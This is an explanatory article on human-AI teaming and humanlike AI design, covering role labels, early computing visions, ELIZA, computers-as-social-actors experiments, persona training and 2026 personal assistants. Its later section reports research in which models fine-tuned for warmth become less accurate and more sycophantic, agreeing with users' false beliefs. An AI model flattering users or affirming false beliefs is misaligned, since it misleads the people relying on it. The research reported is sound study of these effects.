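# AI as teammate or humanlike assistant: how the model works and what it does to human judgement and responsibility

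## What does it mean to call an AI a teammate, an assistant or a tool?

In human-AI teaming, one or more people and one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on each other as they work towards a shared goal. The phrase also refers to a field of research that draws on psychology, computer science and human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. The idea of the computer as a colleague dates from 1960, and companies now sell office software as a "teammate". *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from tools that serve one user and wait for instructions to systems that operate in a team's shared chat and start work without being asked.

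Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. This lets it write, summarise, answer questions and produce computer code. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. Developers turn it into an AI agent by connecting it to other software, such as a calendar or a database, and letting it take actions by itself, over several steps, towards a goal someone has given it. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe such an agent as able to plan, explain its output, hold an exchange over many turns, revise its own work, and act without a person prescribing each step.

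A role label is the word a maker or employer uses to present an AI to the people who work with it. Four labels are common, and none has a fixed meaning. In ordinary use, a tool performs an operation when a person starts it, as a calculator does. An assistant takes on a whole task at a person's request and returns the result for that person to accept or change. A teammate does its own share of a joint task, adjusts to what the others do, and may start work without being asked. An employee has an ongoing job with recurring duties, a manager and access to the organisation's files. The same software can carry any of these labels because whoever presents it chooses the label.

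AI systems given labels from human work, such as "teammate" or "assistant", often also have a human name, a voice or a chatty manner. Humanlike design means features like these, which a maker chooses and which invite people to treat the system as a person. Anthropomorphism means that people attribute human traits, such as intentions or feelings, to something that is not human. The developers of Team Agent, the system that Qadri and colleagues studied, used humanlike design when they instructed it to adopt a friendly, social persona (the consistent character that a language model presents) so that people would engage with it like a teammate. Whether any user then credited Team Agent with moods or motives is a separate question, because humanlike design and anthropomorphism can each occur without the other. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) cites research in which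 people responded socially to machines with no humanlike features.

### Two pictures from the 1960s

In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of how he spent the hours he counted as technical thinking. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that about 85 per cent of that time went on tasks that put him in a position to think, such as finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then only a few seconds seeing what he needed to know. He was his own only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate, but the exercise suggested to him that machines could do most of what filled a researcher's day, provided they could do it without the order being planned in advance.

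Because of that proviso, Licklider thought a better calculator would not be enough. Computers of the time solved problems that someone had already formulated completely. He wanted them to help formulate problems too, by exposing flaws in a line of reasoning as it developed, so that a person could think with a computer as with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own". He borrowed the word symbiosis from biology, where it means two dissimilar organisms living in close union. He contrasted it with "mechanically extended man", in which the operator supplies all the initiative and direction and the machine only extends an arm or an eye.

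Licklider saw the computer as a junior colleague. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, "at least in the early years". The computer would test models against data, run simulations and do the clerical work between decisions. It might also suggest a course of action or recognise a pattern, but in those tasks it would have a "clearly secondary status". Licklider also saw that people would need to instruct the computer as they instruct each other, by saying what to achieve and how to know when it is done, instead of listing the steps in order. An AI agent that accepts a goal in plain English and works out its own steps comes close to what he wanted.

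Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) aimed to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He saw computers as extending a long line of earlier aids, which he sorted into four classes: artifacts (physical objects, including computers), language, methods of working, and training. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with these aids, so a new machine would achieve little without new working habits.

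Engelbart's founding text for the view of the computer as a tool also gives the computer a job title. He describes an architect at a screen three feet across who places a building on a hillside, changes the thickness of a wall and asks for the view from the road. The computer works out that a window will throw glare onto the roadway between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart calls the computer the architect's "clerk", even though every line of the design starts with the architect.

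Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, treats Licklider's and Engelbart's texts as the origin of a sixty-year split between building teammates and building tools, with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's "supertool" as the modern successor to Engelbart's approach. This is a plausible history of influence, but it overstates Licklider's position by calling the partnership "co-equal", since he reserved the goals and the evaluation for people. The two men hardly differed on who decides, but they differed on what they were trying to improve. Licklider wanted to improve the exchange between two unlike parties, while Engelbart wanted to increase one person's powers. If the work comes out wrong, a designer following Licklider would look at the communication between person and machine, and one following Engelbart would look at the person's methods and training.

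### What a machine teammate would have to do

Licklider did not say what a machine must be able to do to count as a colleague. Human-factors researchers took up that question after automation had reached airliner cockpits and military command posts. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) started from what people need to coordinate with one another and named four requirements.

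People who act jointly first enter into what the paper calls a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, to put the team's aims ahead of their own short-term ones, and to warn the others before dropping out. They must also be predictable, so that the others can plan around them, and directable, so that each can change what the others are doing when conditions change. Finally, they must maintain common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions that make a brief message understandable. Klein and colleagues saw the need for common ground in an Army exercise. When a critical event appeared on a large shared display, the brigade commander called one of his staff to make sure that person had seen it, because he couldn't tell from the technology.

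From these requirements they derived ten challenges. To be a team player, a machine must

1. take on the Basic Compact, and signal when it cannot do its part;
2. model what the other participants intend and how they are getting on;
3. act predictably, and predict what others will do;
4. accept direction;
5. make its own status and intentions obvious;
6. interpret the signals that others give of theirs;
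7. negotiate goals when the situation changes;
8. plan collaboratively, with software that treats every plan as provisional;
9. help to manage attention, without flooding people with trivial messages;
10. help to keep down the time and effort that coordination costs.

The list of challenges leaves out skill at the task itself, and an example from aviation shows why. When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. The crew may learn of the problem only when the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, and then they take over late and unprepared. The autopilot has done its own job well but failed as a teammate, because it gave the crew no early warning. The usual remedy is an alarm, but a fixed threshold tends to trigger it too early or too late. The challenges can also conflict. A system that adapts to its operator's style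 becomes harder to predict, and Klein and colleagues expected operators to respond by adapting less themselves.

They concluded that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact. At best, machines might one day be team members in the way that a young child or a novice is, taking things literally, anticipating poorly and missing nuance. Part of this assessment is now out of date, because language models can handle loosely worded requests that no agent could have handled in 2004. Common ground has been harder to achieve. Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 users across 11 teams and found that Team Agent had broad technical abilities but still struggled with the unwritten practices that each team's work depended on.

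*Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, a later paper by some of the same researchers (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues), gives interdependence the central role in designing machines that function "less like tools and more like teammates". An abstract on this approach in the CPS-VO online archive contrasts the interdependent teammate with the remotely operated tool and the independent automaton. This usefully corrects the common assumption that a machine becomes more of a teammate as it becomes more autonomous, since a robot that works without anyone's help, and that nobody needs to talk to, is not a teammate.

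### The current definition

In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature and proposed a definition that other researchers have since adopted as a reference point. It treats teaming as a process, so a team is defined by how its members work as well as who they are. The team includes at least one person and at least one AI system with some autonomy. Each acts as a team member and has capabilities the other lacks, and they work interdependently towards a common goal. Their roles change during the work, so they need to coordinate and communicate in both directions. Under the definition, successful teaming requires both sides to share their intentions, have the same picture of the current situation, and have a compatible understanding of the task and of each other (a "shared mental model"). It also requires trust within the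 team.

Much of this restates the 2004 list. The weak spot is the phrase about acting as team members, which assumes what it should explain. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, ask how a researcher could use it to tell an AI teammate from a tool, and what it would mean to share a goal with an AI. They remark that one could, with some generosity, find teaming qualities in a calculator.

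Other researchers have tried to draw the line more sharply. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, define the AI in a team as having at least partial self-governance over its decisions, adaptation or communication. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* focuses instead on users, who must see the AI as something that pursues goals and makes decisions before they can see it as a teammate. A system can meet one criterion but not the other. An autopilot governs much of its own behaviour, but a pilot may still regard it as equipment, while a chatbot that does nothing until someone types may strike its user as a partner. So when a company calls its product a teammate, the word may describe what the software does, how people see it, or only how the company would like them to see it.

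### One budget under four labels

Suppose a small charity needs a budget for next year, and its treasurer uses an AI to draft it.

If the AI is a tool, the treasurer builds the budget and uses the software for single operations, such as projecting the heating bill from the last three winters. If it is an assistant, the treasurer asks for a complete draft based on last year's accounts. The AI gathers the figures, picks the categories, assumes a rate of inflation and returns a document, which the treasurer corrects and approves. But the treasurer can only review the choices they notice, and may approve the assumed inflation rate without examining it. Some of the decisions have then moved to the AI, even though the treasurer gives the final approval.

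As a teammate, the AI takes part in the finance committee's group chat. It infers from the conversation that the committee plans to hire a second caseworker, reopens the draft without being asked, points out that the salary would reduce the reserves, and proposes a smaller travel budget. The treasurer objects, and the two debate the change. As an employee, the AI is the budget officer. It prepares the budget every autumn because that is its job, moves money between headings up to a set limit, and reports to a manager.

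| Label | Who starts the work | Who decides | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The treasurer, at every step | The treasurer | The treasurer |
| Assistant | The treasurer, once | The AI on details, the treasurer on the whole | The treasurer |
| Teammate | Either of them | Each on its own part, the committee on the whole | The treasurer and committee, though they may feel that the AI shares the blame |
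| Employee | The AI, as part of its standing duties | The AI up to a limit, the manager above it | The manager and the charity |

The first two columns change a great deal from top to bottom, but the last barely changes. Lou and colleagues say that one of the main differences between an AI and a human teammate is that the AI cannot be entirely responsible for its decisions or actions. A human budget officer who hides a deficit can lose the job, but software has no job to lose in that sense. The consequences therefore fall on people and organisations, however the label makes those people feel.

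Team Agent is a real system that fits the teammate row. More than 20 teams at a large technology company used it over five months. Developers gave it a memory specific to each team and its own account, so that a team could grant it the same access to files as a human colleague. It acted on requests, for example to send someone the background documents ten minutes before a meeting. It could also act without being asked, by scheduling a meeting when it inferred from a chat that one was needed, or by reporting a software bug that people had only been discussing. It could open private conversations, but only with people who had agreed to that.

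### What researchers have studied as teaming

Most of the experimental evidence comes from much simpler arrangements. Hughes and Habli searched three databases for papers published before April 2025 with the phrase "human-AI team" or a close variant in the title or keywords. They narrowed 552 results to 53 papers, which reported 54 experimental studies. They sorted the studies using a classification psychologists developed for human teams, based on four features: how members' work depends on one another, whether members can swap roles, who leads, and how messages pass between members. Five types of team accounted for 42 of the studies.

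| Type | Studies | Members | How the work runs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | 18 | One person, one AI | The AI gives its output, then the person decides | Identifying dog breeds and everyday objects in pictures |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more | Everyone works at once, in different roles, and shares the lead | A simulated reconnaissance flight with an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer |
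| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person, one AI | They go back and forth under one leader, and usually neither could finish alone | A cooking game in which each controls different steps |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI | Both do the same job and share the lead | Scoring goals in the video game *Rocket League* |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more | All do the same job and share the lead | A quiz in which three or four people and an AI agree on answers |

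One person with one AI was by far the most common team, with 34 cases. In 18 studies, the person accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation and made the final decision. The AI advised people in 32 studies and managed them in 2. Sixteen studies used teamwork games, and in 20 the team's goal was to win a game. Nearly all the studies (52) gave people problems with a correct answer, while 29 included problems without one, such as most budget decisions. No study had a person and an AI negotiate from opposed positions, although goal negotiation was on the 2004 list of challenges.

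Hughes and Habli calculate that a strict reading of the current definition would exclude 25 of the 54 studies, or 46 per cent. It would exclude all 18 of the AI Assistant type because the person could do the whole task alone and keeps control throughout, which makes the AI hard to distinguish from a tool. Schmutz and colleagues had already made the same complaint about many of the AI "team members" in experiments. It would exclude the other seven because the person and the AI do the same job, so neither contributes anything unique. Here the definition looks more at fault than the studies, since two strikers in a football side also do the same job and are still teammates.

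The counts are approximate. The search missed papers that speak of "human-autonomy" or "human-agent" teams, one author did the screening and coding, and some categories made for human teams had to be reinterpreted to fit software. Small errors of this kind would not justify assuming that results carry over from one "human-AI team" to another. Hughes and Habli use leadership as an example. A finding about how a person and an AI share the lead in *Rocket League* is of little use when an AI recommends a label for a picture and a person makes the final decision, even though both experiments pair one human with one machine and both are called teaming.

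The charity's treasurer can therefore learn most from the research about the assistant, where a person checks what a machine has produced, and much less about the teammate in the group chat. Qadri and colleagues observe that the "AI teammate" in earlier experiments was usually a chatbot with a single user, a video game bot, or a hidden human posing as an AI, and that the people working with it were often strangers whom the researchers had brought together.

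## What makes an AI assistant seem like a person?

People anthropomorphise only some things, and only some of the time. Someone may curse a printer for jamming, then open it a minute later and treat it as a machine. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain when people anthropomorphise.

Elicited agent knowledge is what people know about human beings, above all themselves. They acquire it early in life, so it comes readily to mind when they meet something unfamiliar, even more so if it resembles a person. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* lists robot features that have this effect: a human shape, a voice, gestures and a sense that the machine belongs to one's own group. Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict what something will do. Attributing intentions to a thing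 helps people explain its puzzling behaviour, so they should anthropomorphise it more when it acts unpredictably. *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, reports five studies that support this. Sociality motivation is the wish for company, which should make lonely people more inclined to find it in a machine.

A chatbot built on a language model involves all three factors. Its answers vary, so users cannot fully predict them, it is available when nobody else is awake, and, most importantly, it converses. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* treats conversation as one of the most direct signs people have that something has a mind. The paper cites an experiment in which infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped in reply. The infants took the exchange as a sign of an agent, even though the box looked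 like no creature they knew. The three-factor theory therefore predicts that people will often see something human in a chatbot. It does not settle whether they believe the chatbot really has human qualities, which has been uncertain since the first chatbot.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. The program searched each sentence for keywords and ranked them (Weizenbaum, 1966). If a user typed "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranked "I", because Weizenbaum thought that people who speak of everybody usually have someone specific in mind. ELIZA could then ask who in particular the user was thinking of.

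For each keyword, ELIZA had patterns for taking a sentence apart and templates for building a reply. Given "You are very helpful", it swapped "you" for "I", took the words after "are", and attached them to a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I am very helpful". It rotated through the templates to avoid quick repeats. If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark containing the word "my".

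Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without appearing stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about a program that had no purpose in asking and stored almost nothing of what they typed. Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and he saw "a certain danger" in how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding.

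The best-known reaction to ELIZA came from Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew it was a program. Eliza Archaeology's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) collects his accounts of her reaction. She had watched him work on the program for months, then asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he was writing that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot* adds that users still felt a sense of intimacy after he explained how the program worked.

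This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Weizenbaum was recalling what he had seen, and he did not count how many users reacted this way or compare ELIZA with anything else. The Eliza Archaeology researchers also found several versions of his most quoted transcript, which he seems to have tidied for publication. The secretary's request does not show that she thought the machine understood her. She may have wanted her employer out of the room only because she was typing about her private life, as she would if she were writing a diary.

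### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and others at Stanford University ran controlled experiments to test whether findings about how people treat each other still held when a computer replaced one of the people. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) counted thirty-five such studies, covering computers, television and film. Nass and his colleagues held that people act as if a computer deserved human treatment while knowing that it does not, a theory known as "computers are social actors" (CASA).

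One of these experiments deals directly with role labels. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 undergraduates to rank 12 items, such as a flashlight and a compass, by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert. Each student then saw a computer's ranking and discussed every item with the computer in writing. The program based its ranking on the student's own, so an item the student ranked second always came fifth on the computer's list. All the students therefore disagreed with the computer to the same degree, and they all read the same text from it. Afterwards they ranked the items again and filled in questionnaires.

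The researchers varied two things independently, which made four groups. They told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the other half that they were each a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". They also told half the students that they would get the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count.

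The shared evaluation affected every measure. Students who expected it felt more like part of a team, saw the computer as more similar to themselves, thought its information was better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The team name had no detectable effect on any of these. The F statistic compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and a value around 1 or lower gives little evidence of a difference. For the feeling of being a team, F was 12.46 for the shared evaluation and 0.88 for the name. For the change in rankings, it was 10.80 and 0.23.

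Later writers have not always distinguished sharing a team name and colour with a computer from sharing a mark with it. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of on-screen characters in health programmes, reports that people cooperate more with a computer that shares their team colour, but in the 1996 experiment the colour alone had no effect. This should discourage companies that hope people will treat software as a colleague because it is called one. The result could also have a less social explanation than the one Nass and colleagues gave. A student who will get the same mark as the computer has a practical reason to reach agreement with it, and a questionnaire item about "working together" nearly repeats what the experimenter has just told the student. With only 14 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect of the name.

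The CASA experiment that researchers have since checked most closely tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to rate an interviewer's performance more kindly when the interviewer asks than when someone else does. Nass's group had a computer teach students some facts, test them and then praise its own teaching. The students rated the computer's performance either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. With ten students in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other.

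Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average rating of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar infers that the effect was real in the 1990s, when a computer that did anything social was a novelty, and that it wore off as computers became ordinary. Chance explains the failed replication equally well, because the original study's groups of ten could easily produce a large difference. Heyselaar also suggests that people used to cloud services may have assumed the first computer would have access to the ratings they gave on the second, and so been polite on both.

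*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* offers some support for the idea that the effect faded. Adults aged 18 to 29 no longer showed it, but older adults did, particularly those between 43 and 51. Other results count against the theory more broadly. A replication registry lists a failed 2020 attempt to find, with a robot, the politeness effect reported in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999). In *One size fits all?*, participants treated robots less considerately than people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan argue for expanding the theory because people, technologies and the ways people use them have changed.

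These failures undermine the claim, which Heyselaar quotes from Reeves and Nass, that "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media". They are weaker evidence about present-day assistants, because the politeness experiment deliberately used a computer with no name, voice or picture that called itself "this computer" and never "I". Makers of AI assistants now include most of these missing features.

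### Agency, experience and what ratings mean

Seeing a mind in something involves more than one judgement. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Gray, Gray and Wegner surveyed 2,399 people online about 13 characters. These included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot, according to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007). Participants compared pairs of characters on one of 18 mental capacities, such as the ability to feel pain.

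People perceive minds along two dimensions, experience and agency, according to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*. Experience covers hunger, fear, pain, pride and joy, as well as self-awareness and personality. Agency covers self-control, planning, memory, communication and thought. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reports that people usually expect a machine to have some agency, and grant it some, but regard it as unable to feel. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* summarises research in which ChatGPT is similarly seen as having moderate agency and minimal experience. Replika, a companion app that expresses emotion, may score slightly higher on experience.

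A large survey seems to contradict this. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,100 people in ten countries, with 200 in the United States and 100 each in Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. Between August and October 2024, each participant talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language for four to five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told participants they were talking to a chatbot and instructed it not to present itself as human or claim to have a body or emotions.

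Participants then rated the chatbot on five-point scales. Almost 68 per cent chose one of the two most humanlike ratings, while 25 per cent chose one of the two most machinelike. Three quarters rated it as conscious. But in their own words, they gave quite different reasons for feeling that they were or were not talking to a human.

| Quality | Rated the chatbot as having it | Mentioned it in their own words |
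|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 90% | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 78% | 5.5% |
| Consciousness | 75% | under 0.5% |
| Conversation flow | no rating | 32.1% |
| Understanding the user's perspective | no rating | 24.4% |
| Response speed | no rating | 22.5% |
| Authenticity | no rating | 18.4% |

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people anthropomorphise a chatbot because of how it writes and responds, not because they imagine it is sentient. They suggest that asking people directly about consciousness can itself prompt them to agree. That is plausible, but the contrast in the table is less sharp than it looks, because the two columns report answers to different questions. The open question asked what had made the chatbot feel human or not. A smooth conversation is an obvious answer, whereas consciousness is something a person might infer from one. Someone who believed the chatbot was conscious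 could therefore still write only about its quick replies.

The right-hand column also mixes praise and complaints. The researchers counted every mention of speed, whether the participant found it human or mechanical, so the 22.5 per cent includes people who said an instant reply reminded them that they were talking to a machine. A language model sorted all the answers into categories that the researchers had drawn up and tested by hand.

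The 75 per cent figure needs even more care. It combines the top two points on a five-point scale, chosen by people who had just spent a few minutes chatting about things like cooking. "Conscious" is an ambiguous word, and participants saw it in several languages, in some of which it may suggest being alert or deliberate more than having feelings. A rating also doesn't commit anyone to a belief. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users consistently ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledged had none. In a further experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made a chatbot more humanlike, and people rated it as more humanlike but not more conscious, which suggests that the two scales measure different things.

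Ratings are more useful for comparing people's impressions than for counting how many people believe a chatbot is humanlike. If two groups use the same scale after talking to two versions of a chatbot, a difference in their answers shows that the versions struck them differently. Comparing countries is harder. Participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave an average humanlikeness rating of 3.98, against 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The gap may reflect how people in these countries think about machines, but some of it could arise because people in some countries give high ratings more freely. Ratings also tended to rise with a country's cultural distance from the United States, but the correlation of 0.52 could easily be chance with only ten countries.

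When asked whether they would prefer an AI more or less humanlike than the one they had just used, 76.2 per cent of survey respondents said more. This preference has clear commercial importance.

### How a model acquires a character

An assistant's humanlike manner begins with its training text. People wrote most of that text, and it contains their opinions, jokes, apologies and complaints. A model that has learned to continue such text can produce "I was worried about you" without anyone programming the sentiment, because those words are likely to follow the text before them. At this stage the model has no settled character. It continues the opening of a ship's log as the captain and a quarrel on a web forum as whoever posts next.

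Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Many of these are conversations in which an assistant answers a user's requests. Usually, people or other models also judge alternative answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they choose. This teaches the model to write consistently as one character, the assistant. The judges' choices shape that character, perhaps in ways nobody planned. If they tend to choose the friendlier of two correct answers, the model becomes friendlier.

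Some developers also write down the character they want. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one training method in *Claude's Character* (2024). People chose traits, such as curiosity, and the model wrote messages relevant to each trait that a user might send. It then wrote several replies to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted the trait. Anthropic used the rankings for further training, and people checked the effects.

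In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer document, a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. It explains how Claude should behave and why, and lists curiosity, warmth and directness among the traits the company hopes Claude will have. Anthropic compares Claude to an employee, and wants it to treat instructions from a business that uses it much like those of a fairly trusted manager. The company admits the comparison is imperfect, since Claude is not paid and cannot quit as a person can. A business may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

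OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, first published in 2024, which sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority. In *Some Thoughts on Human-AI Relationships* (2025), Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote that the company wanted ChatGPT to be warm and thoughtful without suggesting an inner life. OpenAI therefore would not give ChatGPT a fictional past, romantic interests or a fear of death. In terms of mind perception, the company was trying to make ChatGPT act like a caring person while discouraging users from attributing experience to it. This may be difficult, because warmth in people is a sign of feeling. Researchers also dispute whether developers should train models to act like people.

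After training, a developer can still change the character with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives with the conversation and the user normally does not see. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders for traits such as decency, vibrancy, neuroticism and subservience, each with five settings. Each time a user sent a message, the software inserted the current settings into the prompt, with a description of the behaviour for each. Moving a slider therefore changed the chatbot's personality in the next reply, although the underlying model, GPT-4.1, stayed the same.

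A little text is enough to suggest a personality. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) used a minimal set of cues to make computers seem dominant or submissive. They reported that their 48 participants responded to the computers as they would to people with similar personalities. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it let ChatGPT users choose from a set of personalities. Its release notes, which Jayasiriwardene and colleagues quote, compared using the model to "chatting with a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence".

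### The interface and the assistants of autumn 2026

Users meet this character through an interface, whose maker chooses a name, a voice or a face, and how quickly replies appear. The language model affects only part of this. A short pause before an answer can seem like thought even if the software has held back a finished reply. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the reply speed in their later experiment to imitate human delays. The model's use of "I" comes more directly from training, because it learned from conversations in which each speaker uses the word.

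In the autumn of 2026 several companies released personal assistants that combine such features with the ability to act. One of them, Meta's Muse, appears by default as Jolly, a beige cartoon figure with round black eyes and a slight smile. Users can change its name, looks and clothes, and talk to it by live video. *AI开始“要脸”了* (roughly, "AI starts to want a face"), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), describes how Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, showed his own version on stage. His character, Agrippa, wore a toga and laurel wreath, and it produced a baking recipe and then ordered the ingredients.

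Cue, from the company Manus, has no face, but each Cue agent has its own email address, phone number, cloud computer and digital wallet. It can send messages under its own identity, answer calls and leave a summary, and pay for things within a budget. A user can put several agents in one group chat, where one does research, another analyses the findings and a third writes the report. Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, calls Cue a "person" and has argued that it is worth reconsidering whether something with these possessions and enough intelligence might count as one.

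The two products appeal to different sides of mind perception. Muse's smiling face invites people to imagine feelings, and so to attribute experience to it. A Cue agent's wallet and phone number suggest that it can plan and act, which is agency. Cue's design also affects people who never chose to use it. The owner of a Muse knows that Agrippa is a cartoon, but a florist who gets an email from a Cue agent may have only a name and an address to go on, just as with an email from a customer's human assistant. Unless the message discloses that an AI wrote it, the florist may not consider whether the sender is a machine.

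Memory and unprompted action make an assistant seem to persist when nobody is using it. Muse draws on long-term memory and the user's emails and calendar, and continues its tasks after the user has closed the app. Earlier chatbots responded only when someone typed. In *The AI Assistant Wars*, Siegler (2026) thinks that acting first helps because people faced with a blank box and a system that could do almost anything often cannot think what to ask. He lists Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Instinct as assistants that act first, and adds that the familiar messaging format makes people more willing to try them. If the three-factor theory is right, unprompted action may also increase anthropomorphism, because a system that starts things by itself is harder to predict, though nobody has yet shown this effect for these products.

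Dots is part of ChatGPT, while Instinct comes from a start-up also called Instinct. The Economist's *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026) describes the new products as following many earlier attempts, including Siri, which Apple acquired in 2010 and which the magazine calls "disappointingly moronic". Voices have improved since Siri. According to Ifeng, a voice model that OpenAI introduced in July 2026 can listen while it speaks and make small sounds of agreement, as people do on the phone. This imitates the conversation flow that participants in the ten-country survey mentioned most often.

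Ifeng attributes the trend mainly to competition. It says ordinary users can no longer tell the leading models apart by ability, so companies compete on personality, which is harder to copy and keeps people coming back. But an assistant's popularity is weak evidence that people use it for its personality. Siegler notes that Muse was still the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store a month after its launch. That may also be because it orders groceries and because Meta can promote it to billions of people through its other apps.

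### Measuring humanlike behaviour, and a cost of warmth

A single question and answer can miss much of what makes a chatbot seem human. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) therefore measured 14 behaviours over conversations of several turns. Some concerned the model itself, such as using "I" or claiming to have feelings or a body, and others its relationship with the user, such as expressing empathy or approving of what the user had said. They had one language model play the user and others label the behaviours in the replies, which let them test four leading models of the time on many conversations.

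All four assistants behaved much alike. They used the first person and built a relationship with the user, mostly through empathy and approval, far more often than they claimed to have a body or a life history. More than half of the behaviours first appeared after the opening exchange, so a test that stops at one reply would miss them. To check that the labels matched what real users notice, the researchers had 1,101 people talk to a chatbot that showed either many or few of these behaviours. People whose chatbot showed many of them perceived it as more humanlike.

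These models rely heavily on warmth, which may have drawbacks. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on answers rewritten to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then compared each warmer model with its original on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

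The warm models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher on average, and 10 to 30 points higher in some conditions. When a user's message expressed sadness, the average gap widened to about 12 points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. People can behave similarly when they would rather comfort a friend than correct them. The models probably learned this behavior from human writing, in which kindness and agreement often go together.

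Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever its content, so the researchers also trained models to sound cold. Those models did not lose accuracy in the same way, which suggests that the warmth itself caused the loss. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on such tests could release one without noticing that it had become less accurate.

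It is uncertain how far the result applies to Muse or Dots. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers added warmth to finished models in a single step. A company can instead train for warmth and accuracy together and penalise flattery throughout. The experiment shows that making a model warmer can make it less accurate even when nobody has asked it to flatter, but it does not establish that warmth makes every assistant less accurate.

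## Does humanlike design make people trust and rely on AI more?

Researchers' main concern about humanlike design is that it makes people believe and follow AI too readily. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the humanlike quality of language models' text as the most fundamental of several model characteristics that can contribute to overreliance, or accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. The concern is popular, but experiments support it less than one might expect, partly because many of them measure something other than overreliance.

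### Trust and correct reliance

Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire. Trust also shows in behaviour, for example when someone accepts advice without checking it or lets a system handle money. Correct reliance is harder because a person has to accept the AI's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The charity's treasurer could give the budget assistant six out of seven for trust and still redo all its sums, or give it three and accept the draft because the committee meets in an hour.

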